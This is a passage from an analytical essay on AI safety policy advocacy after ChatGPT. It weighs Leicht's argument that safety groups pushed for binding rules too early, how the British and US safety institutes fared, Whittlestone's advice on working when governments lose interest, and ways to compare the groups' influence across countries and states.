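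Even after Democrats won both chambers in November, some of their incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Lau and colleagues also describe how a different event revived export controls, one of the safety field's older causes. Allegations that a large Nvidia customer in Singapore had helped China obtain restricted chips, and that one of its former executives was a Chinese intelligence asset, led to a push for stricter controls. CSET's researchers had argued for controls on chipmaking equipment since 2020, but chips became urgent in Congress that month only after the allegations.

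### Did the groups push for rules too early?

In December 2024, Leicht argued that safety groups had misjudged the policy window that ChatGPT opened. They had asked for binding rules on dangers that mostly did not exist yet, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials tend to remember the frightening scenario and forget the caveats, so when it doesn't happen, they may disbelieve later warnings that rest on better evidence. He thought this had already begun with warnings about biological weapons, where advocates lost credibility after new evidence suggested that the current risk was limited.

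He also thought such rules were bound to be unpopular, because companies face the paperwork immediately but nobody can see the disaster a rule may prevent years later. Opponents also got to know one another during each campaign, and he expected those who had fought California's SB 1047 to do better next time.

He would have used the window to build up the AI safety institutes. Few industries had resisted them, and their staff could gain expertise and a reputation that would give them influence once the dangers became concrete. He wanted governments to fund the institutes properly and protect them in law. He admits he is assuming that smaller accidents will alert people before AI becomes very dangerous.

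Leicht was right about the opposition, which came back with super PACs and a campaign to block state laws. Yet California and New York both passed frontier AI laws in 2025, when public interest in catastrophe was low. California's law grew out of the veto of SB 1047, so the failed bill probably helped the weaker one pass. Leicht could reply that the states got their laws by dropping most of what would have constrained companies.

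The institutes were less safe from politics than Leicht had hoped. By June 2025 Britain and the United States had both renamed their institutes and changed their priorities. Unlike Biden's executive order, both institutes survived, and they still test models. But a minister can redirect an institute with an announcement, while a state legislature has to pass another bill to undo a law. Leicht partly foresaw this problem, since he wanted governments to give the institutes a legal basis, which Britain still hasn't done.

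The 2026 incidents support his view that smaller accidents would cause alarm without much help from campaigners. His fear that early warnings would ruin the groups' credibility has less support, since lawmakers crowded into Soares's meeting to hear from one of the most pessimistic people in the field. Those lawmakers may not be typical, and others may have stayed away because they had heard the same warnings before.

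Waiting would also have left fewer rules in place that July. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called the incidents a "warning shot". California's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in, thezvi reports, though it is unclear whether SB 53 played any part.

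### Working between crises

After the Paris summit of February 2025 moved away from safety, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, which recommended pursuing several approaches at once. Some people should try to raise interest by making better arguments to officials or the public. Others should accept that officials have different priorities and look for policies that serve those priorities while also making AI safer. For example, a ministry that wants economic growth might pay for AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would also help against engineered pathogens. A ministry worried about cyberattacks has its own reasons to plan for an AI-related emergency.

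She warned against passing off a safety policy as something else. Another danger, which she does not discuss, is that officials who adopt a policy for their own reasons will run it for those reasons. The White House, for example, defended the chip controls as a way to stay ahead of China.

Whittlestone also wanted groups to write detailed plans for rules that were politically impossible at the time, in case an incident revived interest. ControlAI did roughly this, and having a text ready saved time. A British MP introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence eight weeks after the break-in, but the government rejected it and it lacked the votes to pass.

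AI safety researchers have argued online about whether trying to influence governments quietly still makes sense. Some believe that the public shift after ChatGPT made inside influence in Washington irrelevant, so more people should say in public what they believe. Others reply that people changed their minds because they saw what AI could do, which is evidence that demonstrations change minds, not that outspoken individuals do. The 2023 letters would be better evidence for speaking out if they had changed the debate, but even then they might have worked just by telling politicians how many experts were worried.

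Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame private meetings for Congress's failure to legislate. They argue that Chuck Schumer's closed forums in 2023 left the press and the public with little understanding of the bills, so nobody pressed for them. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected in June 2023 to the closed meetings, before most of those bills stalled, so their criticism isn't only hindsight. But they had also taken a side, and they don't show that open hearings would have changed any senator's mind.

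Inside influence seems to have still mattered once AI had public attention. RAND's drafts for Biden's order, the advisers to Britain's taskforce and the think tank staff who helped write the EU's code of practice all came after ChatGPT. Governments that had suddenly decided to act needed people who understood frontier models, and the groups could supply them. But inside influence could not protect the results. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and no large group of voters objected.

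### What comparisons could add

Hatz and colleagues suggest comparing American officials with those in Europe and Asia. This would help because ChatGPT reached many countries at about the same time, while safety groups were active in only some of them. In an invented example, support for compulsory safety tests rises by 20 points among officials in a country with several safety groups, and by 14 points in a similar country with none. The groups might explain the 6-point difference, but the method works only if opinion would otherwise have moved equally in both countries. That is doubtful, since groups tend to open offices where politicians are already receptive.

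Comparing countries gives some evidence of the groups' influence, but the countries also differed in other ways. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 over privacy concerns, and China put an AI law on its legislative agenda that year. Neither government needed Western safety groups to persuade it to act. Britain, where the groups were strong, chose to hold a summit on catastrophic risk. But Britain also had Google DeepMind in London and a prime minister looking for an international role. France opposed binding rules for foundation models, and it had Mistral to protect.

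Comparing issues within one country avoids some of these differences. Safety groups played little part when American states passed laws on deepfakes, profiling and police use of AI soon after ChatGPT, or when voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they were asked. But safety groups were among the official sponsors of California's two frontier AI bills. The case for their influence would be much stronger if researchers looked at all fifty states and found frontier laws only where such groups had lobbied. If a few states had passed similar laws without them, that would suggest legislators can do so without the groups' prompting.
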